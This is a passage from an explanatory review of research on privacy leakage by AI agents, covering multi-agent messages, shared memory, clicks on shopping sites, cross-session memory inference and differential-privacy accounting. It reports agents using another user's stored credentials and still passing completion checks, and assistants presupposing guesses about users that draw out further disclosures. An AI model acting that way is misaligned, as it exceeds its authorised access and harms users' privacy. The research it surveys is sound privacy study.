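To measure this, they ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models. The median scenario had 29 private fields, of which the task required three. They ran each scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. These are the rates for the two-agent version:

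| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

Almost every run with a leak had one in the messages between the agents. Checking the shared memory as well found no more leaking runs, but leaked information stored there may matter more than a leaked message because it can remain after the run ends.

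#### How much does checking the output miss?

In 2,076 of the paper's 4,979 runs (41.7%), the final output was clean but another channel leaked. Since only 68.9% of runs leaked at all, checking the output alone misses about 60% of the runs that leaked, which explains why the paper says such checks miss the majority of violations. Its abstract also says they miss 41.7% of violations, and later work repeats that figure, but 41.7% is a share of all runs. The share of individual violations missed is unknown because the researchers recorded only whether each channel leaked in a run, not how many times.

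Some runs leaked only internally, so a check of the final answer would miss them. Their share of all runs that leaked differs greatly between models, as the last column of the next table shows.

| Model | Final output leaked | Only internal channels leaked | Leaking runs that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 41.3% | 61% |
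| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 34.2% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least, both in its final outputs and overall, but it also had the largest share of its leaks outside the final output. These models are old, but the pattern shows that a model can score well on its final outputs and still leak information in earlier steps.

With one agent, 43.2% of final outputs leaked, compared with 27.2% with two, so someone who tested only outputs would prefer the two-agent version. El Yagoubi and colleagues compare the 43.2% with the two-agent version's total leak rate of 68.9% and conclude that a second agent raises total exposure by a factor of 1.6. The comparison is uneven because they checked three channels in the two-agent version but only the output in the single-agent version, and a single agent can also leak through its tool calls. In a smaller test of 100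 scenarios per model, agents sent protected data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, while almost none of their final outputs leaked.

#### How firm are the rates?

Half of the scenarios included an attack, but attacks don't explain the high leakage rate for internal messages, which was 69.3% even in the runs without one. The paper's attack-free tests of four popular agent frameworks gave much lower rates, with between 28% and 35% of runs leaking through messages between agents. The paper attributes these lower rates to the absence of attacks, but that contradicts its own 69.3% figure, which also came from attack-free runs.

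In another set of attack-free scenarios, chosen for testing defences, the final output this time leaked more often than the internal channels, in 48% of runs compared with 31%. An output filter cut leakage in the final output to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%, because it didn't check the internal messages.

All these rates count a message as a leak if it carries more than the task requires, even between agents with the same owner. If the receiving agent belongs to a supplier, the message is also an ordinary disclosure to an outsider.

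### Who else receives the secret?

Counting the runs that leak doesn't show how many parties learn the secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran their 485 AgentLeak scenarios with different numbers of agents and different rules about who could message whom. They recorded whether the protected value reached an agent that wasn't in the original scenario. The next table gives the results without an attack.

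| Structure | Agents | Value reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent can message every other | 4 | 45.6% |
| Every agent can message every other | 7 | 44.1% |
| Every agent can message every other | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

In the hierarchy, the rate rose to 52.2% when the researchers simulated an adversary inside the system. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% for every structure. A tester who counted only leaking scenarios would see little difference between two agents and seven, even though the seven-agent hierarchy had given the secret to someone new in about half of the scenarios.

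How the agents are connected seems to matter more than how many there are. Increasing the number from four to ten made no clear difference when all the agents could talk to one another, whereas results for the three seven-agent structures ranged from 35.3% to 49.9%. In a hierarchy, a worker's information may have to pass through a middle manager to reach the top, so the middle manager gets it too.

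The experiment's design partly explains both ends of this result. The rate with two agents is zero because there are no added agents to receive the protected value. The added agents also had no permission to see that value, so every disclosure to them counts as unauthorised. A company that added an agent as a middle manager would probably let it see some of what it manages.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios, which is harder to accept because it exceeds the share with any unauthorised disclosure at all. They found that the choice of software for coordinating the agents could change leakage by a factor of 150 even when the structure stayed the same, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for hierarchies in general.

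#### Filtering by recipient

A filter on internal messages can reduce leakage, but it must still let the agents do their work. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tested one on 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that checks whether each recipient is allowed to have a value before removing it. It left 29.3% of the unauthorised disclosures in place, about the same as a filter that removed every sensitive value it detected (28.3%). But it preserved 94.1% of the authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5% for the other filter. Nearly all the remaining leaks were values the detector had failed to recognise, which checking the recipient can't prevent.

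### What clicks reveal

An agent can disclose a user's information to a website through what it clicks as well as what it types. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with diabetes who wants affordable glucose test strips and whose messages also mention a divorce. The agent could type "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search box, or it could search for the strips alone and then click on a product labelled "Divorce Party". Either way, the shop can record the divorce.

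The researchers ran agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites, with 180 shopping tasks, three OpenAI models and two kinds of agent software, for 1,080 runs in all. They divided disclosures by channel (typed text or actions such as clicking and scrolling) and by whether the information was explicit or merely implied. In the set-up behind their main claim, GPT-4o used the Browser-Use software on Amazon:

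| | Typed text | Clicks, filters and scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 182 | 905 |
| Implied | 325 | 45 |

Roh and colleagues conclude that actions reveal five times as much as text, but that ratio covers only explicit disclosures. When implied disclosures are included, actions account for just under twice as many events as text. However, when the same model and software were used to shop on eBay, typed text produced more explicit disclosures than actions did, 58 compared with 28.

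These are counts of events, not of secrets or affected users. The 905 events come from 90 tasks, about ten per task, and an agent that reveals the same preference with every click adds to the count each time. Some of the revealed details are trivial, such as a preference for Bluetooth.

The counts of implied disclosures may be too high because the judge had the user's request, a list of the private details and the agent's stated next goal, whereas a shop sees only the agent's actions. Someone who already knows about the divorce will more easily see a hint of it in a shopping trip. However, a real shop could also combine the visit with the customer's earlier purchases.

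Telling the agent not to use irrelevant information seemed to increase disclosures. In a small test with 13 fictional users, they rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have drawn the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. Removing those details before the agent started worked better, and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points.

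### Which of these would a test of the final answer see?

In the table below, the final answer is the last thing the agent writes, whether to the user or someone else. The table includes search queries and reasoning traces, which the studies of combined inference measured.

| Where information goes | Measured by | Visible in the final answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Into the agent's context, beyond what the task needs | Zhang and colleagues; Ngong and colleagues | Only if the agent repeats it |
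| Into a message written from search results | Fu and colleagues | Yes, if that message is the last output |
| Into tickets, notes and other tool arguments | Hu and colleagues; El Yagoubi and colleagues | No |
| To another agent on the same job | El Yagoubi and colleagues | No |
| To agents added by the system's structure | Ogundoyin and Ikram | No |
| Into shared memory | El Yagoubi and colleagues | No |
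| To a website, through clicks and scrolling | Roh and colleagues | No |
| To a search provider, through queries | Gurung and colleagues | No |
| Into a reasoning trace | Qiao and colleagues | Only if the answer also states it |

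## What changes when the agent writes to memory?

A memory record outlasts the run that produced it. If Ines's assistant notes "Keep Thursdays 2–4 free: clinic", the word "clinic" may reappear in its context a month later, when she asks for something unrelated and neither the receipt nor the directory entry is in the prompt. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent forgets everything after each task, a designer can check its safety one task at a time. With memory, a run that discloses nothing can still store information that a later run leaks.

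### How memory brings facts together

Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the code used to book it in another. In a third, the user comes across a public directory entry, which says that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single session shows that the user is having counselling, but the three together do. They can come together at any stage of memory:

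| Stage | What happens | How the facts can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The software stores a conversation, a summary or a list of facts | One record covers several sessions |
| Update | New information revises, links or merges with older records | "Appointment on Friday" becomes "counselling on Friday" |
| Retrieve | The software selects records and adds them to a new prompt | Three separate records reach the model together |
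| Use | The model writes an answer | The model works out the connection and states it |

The user's reply can then strengthen what is in memory, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and the cycle starts again.

A filter could catch a record that contains the word "clinic", but it would have no basis for blocking any of these three records. When the assistant stores the date, it hasn't yet stored the other two records or received the task in which connecting them would be inappropriate. If the filter blocked all dates and codes, the assistant couldn't remind anyone of an appointment. Deleting the records after a leak doesn't help either, because the recipient already has the information.

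This problem doesn't arise in CIMemories, where the stored facts were complete from the start.

### Secrets spread over several sessions

Yang and colleagues built MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases, to measure how often such connections leak. In one case, four sessions together reveal that a user is repaying rent arrears through a neighbourhood centre, with a payment due on a set date. The user later wants a message asking a letting desk to change a payment date, and the message doesn't need to mention the arrears.

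Three language models checked each case. All three had to agree that no single session linked the user to the secret, and at least two had to recover the whole secret from the full history. None could recover it after the researchers broke a link between the sessions.

Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order. For the later task, each system retrieved up to five records, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answer under instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the service, the place and the date, and tied them to the user.

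| What the model received | Service, place and date all present | Disclosed | Disclosed when given every stored record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem records | 100.0% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| MemGPT records | 100.0% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Mem0 records | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem records | 81.5% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| MemoryBank records | 98.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| LangMem records | 60.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Full conversations | 100.0% | 22.9% | – |

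Disclosure was lower with every memory system than with the full conversations, partly because the systems lost clues. LangMem often failed to store all three clues. Mem0 nearly always stored them but often failed to retrieve them. A memory system that stores and retrieves clues more reliably might therefore lead to more disclosure.

A test of any one session would have found no secret to leak. A single-turn test with the full conversations in its prompt would have overstated disclosure for all six systems, by 9 to 17 percentage points. It would also have missed 56 of the 168 leaks across those systems, because in those cases the model did not disclose the secret when it had the full conversations.

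Those 56 cases don't prove that memory created the leak, because small changes in the prompt can also change the outcome. With A-Mem, switching from the retrieved records to the whole memory store changed the result in 39 cases, although the total rose only from 40 to 43.

#### Removing the links between records

Lost details can't fully explain the lower rates, because A-Mem and MemGPT supplied all three details every time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether disclosure also depends on clues that several records concern the same person. When a name or identifier recurred across records, they replaced it with a different label in each clause. They then compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date all stayed visible.

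| Input | Disclosed before | Disclosed after |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem records | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| MemGPT records | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| Full conversations, as separate records | 25.6% | 8.7% |

Disclosure fell by more than half after this change, but a privacy check that looks only for sensitive values would find the same values before and after it.

The change also made the assistant less useful. On tasks that required specific content, refusals rose from 10.1% to 19.8% with A-Mem and from 13.6% to 24.5% with MemGPT. Some of the fall in disclosure may therefore come from the model refusing to answer.

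#### Why the rates are lower than in TOP-Bench

Models disclosed 88.6% of the secrets in TOP-Bench, where the pieces of each secret are in separate tool results within one task. Memory explains little of the difference between TOP-Bench and MemJoin, because MemJoin's rate was only 22.9% even with every clue in the prompt. MemJoin's instruction not to volunteer private facts probably isn't the main reason either, because its model answered without reasoning first, and privacy instructions barely helped models in TOP-Bench that did the same.

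The tasks and the scoring differ more. Unlike in TOP-Bench, an agent can often do a MemJoin task without discussing the records that hold the clues. MemJoin also counts a leak only if the agent reveals all three details. A message that mentioned the rent arrears and the neighbourhood centre but not the date wouldn't count, though the user probably wouldn't consider the secret safe.

The model was also weak, completing only 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks with retrieved records. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, and disclosure ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. Ability had no consistent effect on disclosure. The larger of two Gemma models disclosed less than the smaller one, but Qwen3.8-27B disclosed more when it reasoned first. These results may not carry over to the strongest models.

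#### What reduced disclosure

The researchers tried five remedies, with these results for A-Mem:

| Remedy | Disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Remove links between records | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Mask names, places, dates and similar details | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Retrieve only one record | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Filter the finished answer | 0.0% | 27.8% |

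The filter had two advantages that may explain part of its lead. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did the filtering, and that model had a description of what each recipient was allowed to know, which a real assistant may lack. The rise in completed tasks is also misleading, because for 84 of the 288 tasks, an answer counted as complete only if it left out unrelated personal details, so deleting those details raised the score. On the other 204 tasks, average completion across the six systems fell slightly, from 13.6% to 12.0%.

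### When memory draws out more information

MemJoin fixed the user's messages in advance. In real use, an assistant's memory affects its replies, and its replies affect what the user says next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied this feedback loop with 300 simulated users, who each had 80 sessions with an assistant. Each user's 24 attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and health insurance, came from a real response to a US census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated the users, and four other models were each used in turn as the assistant.

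The assistant could read summaries of all earlier sessions in one condition and none in the other. The software kept every summary in both conditions, so any difference between the two sets of summaries came from the conversations. The assistant's model later tried to infer the 24 attributes from these summaries.

After 80 sessions, the models correctly inferred a weighted average of 59.3% of the attributes with memory and 53.3% without it. The difference is more informative than either figure because several attributes have only two possible values, so a guess will often be right.

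The gap generally widened over the sessions. At first, memory could reduce what the record revealed, because conversations with memory were shorter and users wrote less. This lasted for up to about half of the sessions with Qwen3.8-27B, so a shorter test could have made memory appear to improve privacy.

The percentages measure what someone could learn by obtaining the record, which in El Yagoubi and colleagues' terms is exposure and not yet leakage.

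#### How a guess becomes a recorded fact

Memory made almost no difference to what users disclosed in the first message of a session. But after the assistant's first reply, users stated the value of an attribute in 18.5% of their messages with memory and 12.1% without it.

In one simulation, a user mentioned changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant treated the shift work as a known fact. The user agreed and added a new detail, which also went into the record. With memory, 38.1% of the assistant's replies mentioned something about the user that came only from earlier sessions.

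Users often neither confirmed nor corrected the assistant's assumptions. The model that wrote the summaries was told to record only what the user had said, but it sometimes recorded these assumptions too. The assistant's guess could then return in a later session as a fact about the user. Few of the values the assistant carried forward were wrong, but users corrected only 31% of the wrong ones, and 45% went into the record again.

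Refusing to discuss an attribute could also give it away. In one version of the experiment, Kaneko and colleagues told the simulated users not to state their attributes and blocked messages that did. When the assistant brought up health insurance, uninsured users declined to discuss it 21% of the time and insured users 7%. After a refusal, the model's next inference was right 41% of the time for uninsured users, compared with 27% without a refusal, and 71% of the time for insured users, compared with 90%. The model seems to have treated a refusal as a sign that the user had no insurance. These refusals reflect what Claude treats as sensitive, and real people might behave differently.

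#### Effects beyond the next message

Kaneko and colleagues tested how far the effect of a reply extends by editing ten sessions to remove everything the assistant said about a random group of attributes. Users then disclosed 37 of every 1,000 of those attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 of the other attributes.

That is a reduction of 21 per 1,000. The researchers separately measured how removing such remarks changed the user's next message, and this predicted a reduction of only about 9 per 1,000. A single-exchange test would therefore have missed more than half of the effect. The missed part presumably arose because each disclosure gave the assistant more to bring up later.

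#### Which remedy worked

Kaneko and colleagues tested remedies with two of the models. Helpfulness and continuity with earlier sessions are scores out of five.

| Condition | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with an instruction about replies | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, with anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
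| Memory, with anonymised user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The instruction told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. This removed the extra exposure that memory had caused and kept most of the gain in quality. Anonymising the text removed more information, but also much of what makes memory useful. Even with the instruction, the record itself revealed about as much as it would have if the assistant had never read it. Someone who obtained the record could therefore still infer half of the attributes.

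A pilot with eight people suggests the same. Each had 30 conversations with an assistant whose memory switched on or off every five sessions, and they were told not to state any of eight attributes. Across all participants, the model inferred 31 attributes correctly for the first time in sessions with memory, and only 7 in sessions without it. For seven of the eight people, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't recall stating.

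### Memories from the wrong area of life

An assistant can also use a memory where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories about a user and a question from a different area of life. For example, the memories might be about the user's education and the question about a health problem. A judge decided whether irrelevant memories had clearly influenced the answer.

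The median failure rate was 53% over 200 cases. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of them and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B in 91%. These rates are high by design, because the researchers searched for cases that made other models fail and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad.

The answer also goes to the user, who already knows everything in it. An unwanted mention of the user's schooling violates their privacy only if someone else sees the answer. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models misjudge which memories are relevant than that they disclose secrets. The same misjudgement would do more harm in an agent that sends messages itself, but Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test agents with tools.

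The researchers tested whether a longer conversation makes the problem worse by placing 150 of the benchmark's questions at the end of multi-turn conversations. Failure rates stayed close to those for a single turn. For this kind of mistake, a single-turn test seems to be a good substitute for a longer one, provided its prompt contains the memories. The researchers supplied the memories ready-made, so the result doesn't cover how an agent comes to store them.

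Filtering out irrelevant memories before they reach the model can also remove memories it needs. One method keeps only memories that are close enough in meaning to the question. Its strictest setting cut the average failure rate from 50% to 0%, but on a separate set of questions that needed a memory, failures rose from 20% to 97%. Using a language model to choose the memories had a smaller effect, lowering inappropriate use from 50% to 31% and raising failures on the questions that needed a memory from 19% to 27%.

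### When several people share an agent

If a team shares one system, the system's memory can carry information from one user to another. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) introduces 265 scenarios in which a team has to make a decision, such as whether to discharge a hospital patient. It labels each fact by whether the decision requires it and which team members may know it. For instance, a colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

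In the main test of memory, each user had a separate agent that could message the others. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one version, each agent also had a private memory and could read and write a shared one.

| | No memory | Private and shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Facts unsuitable for the task that appeared in messages, with the strictest privacy prompt | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Facts that reached a user who should not have them, across three privacy prompts | 14.9–28.0% | 35.6–50.0% |

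The agents sent fewer messages because they could look things up in memory, and many of the privacy violations moved from messages to memory. Checking only the messages would therefore make memory appear to improve privacy. Memory did help the agents gather 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed.

Gupta and colleagues count a fact as having reached a user once it is in a memory that the user's agent can read, even if the agent never mentions it. The fact counts if this happens in at least one of three runs. Some of the labels are also debatable, because human annotators agreed with only 80.6% of the labels for who may know what.

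Agents were most likely to leak facts that seemed relevant to the task. When a single agent held all the information, it passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task required. Ines's treatment is one such detail, because it is why she is busy on Thursdays.

#### Whose record is it?

In *PiSAs*, memory lasts for only one run, so the results don't show what happens when one person's information resurfaces in another person's task weeks later. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies a case of this, in which agents store several users' passwords and access tokens in a shared memory. Even without an attacker, an agent sometimes used one person's credentials to do another person's task. In 29 runs, the agent used someone else's token and still passed the official task-completion check.

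This happened mainly when the memory held no credential of the user's own for an app but held exactly one of someone else's, worded as if it belonged to the user. Recording each credential's owner makes such mistakes much less likely. Recording owners also helps protect ordinary memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments in which searching a shared store returned other users' records, and separating the stores or checking each record's owner prevented this.

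*AgentKernel* (2026) stores a label with every record and keeps memories private unless someone authorises sharing. *DP-MemView* (2026) limits how much an agent's outputs can reveal about a protected attribute over time.

Labelling a record with its owner's name helps less when the record draws on several people's work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group and keeps a shared "playbook" of useful methods. After one scientist runs a series of crystallography experiments, the methods in the playbook may hint at unpublished research. If a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal the research, even if every entry looked like ordinary technical advice when the agent wrote it.

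## Can per-step privacy guarantees be added up for an agent?

Suppose a designer shows that each query, message and memory record an agent produces reveals almost nothing about a secret. Whether those small amounts add up to a limit on what the whole run reveals depends on how the designer measured them, as an example with a one-bit secret shows.

### Two harmless bits

Let *S* be 1 if Ines is having treatment and 0 if she isn't. Her assistant flips a fair coin to get a random bit, *R*. In one step it reveals *R*. In another it reveals *S* xor *R*, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ.

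| *S* | *R* | *S* xor *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

*R* is a coin flip, so it carries no information about Ines. Neither does *S* xor *R* alone, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not she is having treatment. But someone who sees both bits knows for certain whether she is having treatment, because the bits differ exactly when she is.

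Assistants don't usually use coin flips, but codes have much the same effect. In the memory example from Yang and colleagues, the booking code could only be understood with the directory, which didn't mention the user.

Mutual information, written *I*(*S*; *Y*), is the average number of bits that an output *Y* reveals about *S*. For two outputs, the chain rule gives the total:

*I*(*S*; *Y*₁, *Y*₂) = *I*(*S*; *Y*₁) + *I*(*S*; *Y*₂ | *Y*₁)

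The last term is what *Y*₂ reveals about *S* to someone who already knows *Y*₁. In the example, *Y*₁ is *R* and *Y*₂ is *S* xor *R*. The first term is zero, and the last is one bit if both values of *S* are equally likely. A designer who tested the second step alone would measure *I*(*S*; *Y*₂), which is zero.

Measuring each step separately therefore can't bound what the steps reveal together, however small the measurements are. The correct total is the sum of what each step reveals given everything the observer already knows. That is difficult to measure for an agent because the observer may know things that never appeared in the run, such as an address that Paul can look up.

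### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals regardless of what the observer already knows. It does this by comparing what a procedure would output on two datasets that differ only in the thing to be protected, such as one person's record. Researchers call such datasets neighbours. In the standard definition, given by Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, a randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *X* and *X*′ and every set of outputs *A*:

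Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *A*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *A*] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing the protected record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%. The parameter δ is a small allowance for outputs that exceed this limit, and a guarantee with δ = 0 is called pure.

A pure guarantee also limits what an observer can infer, since the output can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. If Paul thinks there is a 10% chance that Ines is having treatment, an output with ε = 0.1 can raise it to 10.9% at most. With ε = 2 the limit is 45%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.96%.

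Privacy at this level requires a lot of noise. Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question about Ines and sometimes lies at random. To achieve ε = 0.1, it can tell the truth only 52.5% of the time. One such answer is almost useless, although averaging thousands of answers about different people could still produce a useful statistic.

### Two ways to add up the cost

Basic composition is simple addition: the total ε is at most the sum of the ε values for each step, and the same goes for δ. Advanced composition often gives a lower total for long runs. For *k* steps that each satisfy pure differential privacy with the same ε, the total is at most:

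ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

This holds with a slack of δ′, which the designer chooses. The total can be lower than the sum because the steps partly cancel out. Some noisy outputs point towards the truth and others away from it, and it is very unlikely that they all point the same way. When ε is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps until the second term becomes the larger one.

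With ε = 0.1 per step and a slack of 10⁻⁶, the two bounds are:

| Steps | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

Simple addition gives the lower total for up to 34 steps, so advanced composition doesn't help with short runs. This form of advanced composition also doesn't help when the per-step ε is above about 0.69, because its second term alone is then larger than the simple sum.

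A lower total can still be too high to be useful. Ignoring the slack, a total of 6.3 would allow Paul's 10% suspicion to rise to 98%. These are worst cases, and a real observer might learn much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### Why the two bits don't break the theorem

The composition theorems bound the whole from its parts, which the two-bit example seems to show is impossible. They can do this because they require each step to satisfy its own ε whatever the earlier outputs were, as *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

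The step that reveals *S* xor *R* fails this test. Once the observer knows that *R* is 0, *S* xor *R* is the same as *S*. An output of 1 is then certain if Ines is having treatment and impossible if she isn't, so no finite ε holds for this step. Reversing the order doesn't help, because once the observer has *S* xor *R*, revealing *R* also reveals *S*. The theorem gives a total ε of zero plus infinity, which correctly shows that the two steps together give no protection.

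*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) expresses the privacy loss of a whole interaction as the exact sum of the losses at each step. The loss at step *i* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that step's output under one dataset and its probability under a neighbouring dataset, both given the history so far. If no step's loss can exceed that step's ε for any history, the total can't exceed the sum of the ε values.

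The derivation assumes that whoever chooses the next request knows only the earlier requests and outputs, not the private data. The choice of request then reveals nothing new about that data, so it cancels out of the ratio.

That condition is reasonable for an outside analyst who queries a database. An agent usually violates it, because the model that chooses the next search already has the private records in its context. When Ines's assistant searches for travel times to 14 Alder Street, the search itself discloses the address. To use the theorem, a designer must either keep raw data away from the part of the agent that chooses steps or treat every choice as an output with its own privacy loss.

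### When the steps aren't known in advance

An agent also rarely knows at the start how many steps it will take or what each will cost. Basic and advanced composition let the content of a step depend on earlier outputs, but the costs have to be fixed beforehand. In 2016, Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for interactions where the costs can change too:

- A privacy filter has a fixed budget and stops the interaction before a step that would exceed it.
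- A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and reports an upper bound on what the interaction has spent so far.

With pure differential privacy, a filter can add up the ε values. Regehr and colleagues note that the whole interaction satisfies the privacy budget, with no penalty, even if earlier outputs determined the ε values of later steps. An odometer can't guarantee a limit in advance, but Räisä and colleagues point out that it can support a guarantee after the fact.

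Advanced composition requires a larger privacy budget when used in a filter. Under the formula from Rogers and colleagues, as reproduced by Taylor and colleagues, 100 steps at ε = 0.1 would need a budget of about 8.7 with the same 10⁻⁶ parameter, compared with 6.3 when the per-step guarantees are fixed in advance. Later filters improved on this, but the best general one for (ε, δ) guarantees still has worse constants than composition with guarantees fixed in advance.

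#### The cost of adaptivity

Regehr and colleagues studied exact accounting, which keeps the full distribution of each step's possible privacy losses. This is more precise than a single ε, which describes only a step's worst output and not how often bad outputs occur. The obvious filter would combine these distributions and stop when the result no longer fits the budget.

They prove that this filter can fail, because someone who chooses each query based on earlier answers can exceed the budget even when every query satisfies pure differential privacy. Except in some degenerate cases, the filter is safe for every possible budget only if all the permitted queries, and all combinations of them, can be ranked from most to least private. Few realistic sets of queries meet that condition.

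The failure is limited, however. When the budget is an (ε, δ) pair, the interaction still satisfies differential privacy, with both numbers multiplied by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm) in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. Adaptivity therefore weakens the overall guarantee only modestly when every step has a real guarantee.

#### Using what the outputs revealed

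A filter might also save budget by looking at what each output actually revealed, but Taylor and colleagues show how a plausible version of this fails. Suppose a procedure has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing the whole database and otherwise returns a blank. Before each use, the filter checks whether the chance of exceeding the budget on that step is more than one in a million. It never is, so the filter keeps approving the procedure as long as all previous outputs were blank.

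If the steps are independent, the chance of a full release is about 63% after a million uses and approaches certainty with further use. The filter checks each step correctly but gives no protection over the whole interaction. The paper's own filter avoids this by looking one step ahead and spreading the allowed δ over a maximum number of steps.

A filter that uses the outputs safely can let an interaction run much longer. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how large this advantage can be. It constructs interactions in which most outputs reveal nothing and a few reveal something. A filter with access to the outputs can continue until the first real loss, while one with access only to the record of which procedures ran has to stop much earlier, in case a loss has already occurred.

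An agent's log contains its outputs, so a filter could in principle use them. But the filter would also need the probability that the agent would have produced each output if the secret had been different.

### What an ordinary model step costs

Lahjouji and Colaco point out that differential privacy and the other classic privacy tools were designed for stored data and one-off releases. In moving these tools to agents, giving an ordinary model step a useful ε at all is harder than adapting them to many steps.

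Suppose an assistant writes "clinic" in 90% of its messages when the appointment is in its context, and in 0.001% of them when it isn't. With δ = 0, this step needs an ε of at least ln(90,000), or about 11.4. That is more than 100 steps at ε = 0.1, which add up to 10. If the model always picks its most likely word, there may be no finite ε. Allowing a large δ doesn't solve the problem, because a δ near 0.9 permits disclosure nearly every time.

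The problem isn't limited to quotations. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, give the example of an assistant that books appointments for someone who can't attend in the evening. There are two daytime slots and one evening slot. If the assistant never books the evening slot for a user with this restriction, the definition of differential privacy gives:

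Pr[evening | no restriction] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

A private assistant could therefore almost never book the evening slot, even for people who would prefer it. An assistant that reads the raw data and always chooses the evening when there is no restriction can meet the privacy definition only with δ = 1, which guarantees no privacy. In Lin and colleagues' private version, the assistant chooses only between the two daytime slots.

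The same would apply to Ines. If her assistant never books meetings on Thursday afternoons because of her treatment, it would also have to avoid almost all Thursday afternoon meetings if she weren't having treatment. Otherwise, its bookings would reveal something about whether she is having treatment.

It is also hard to decide which datasets count as neighbours. Ines's treatment left traces in both her calendar and her receipts. If the guarantee covers a change to one record, protecting a fact that affects *k* records multiplies ε by *k* and increases δ even faster. Lin and colleagues measured a related loss of accuracy by training a simple preference model on 24 synthetic profiles with ε = 16. Its balanced accuracy was 79.1% when the guarantee covered one changed label and 57.2% when it covered 16 changed labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

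Differential privacy therefore suits steps whose results can be a little wrong, such as choosing a general style of advice, but not steps that have to get a name, an address or a time exactly right.

### Private memory reads

*DP-MemView* applies differential privacy to the more forgiving kind of step. Its example is a meal-planning app that asks a user's personal agent for advice. The agent never says that the user has diabetes, but the app can infer it after enough suggestions that avoid sugar.

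To prevent this, the model that writes the advice never sees the user's memories. Trusted software reads them and passes on a "view", which is an instruction from a fixed public list, such as to give blood-sugar-conscious advice. The software picks the view at random but favours those that suit the user. The probability of picking view *v* is proportional to:

exp(ε × *u*(*v*) / 2Δ)

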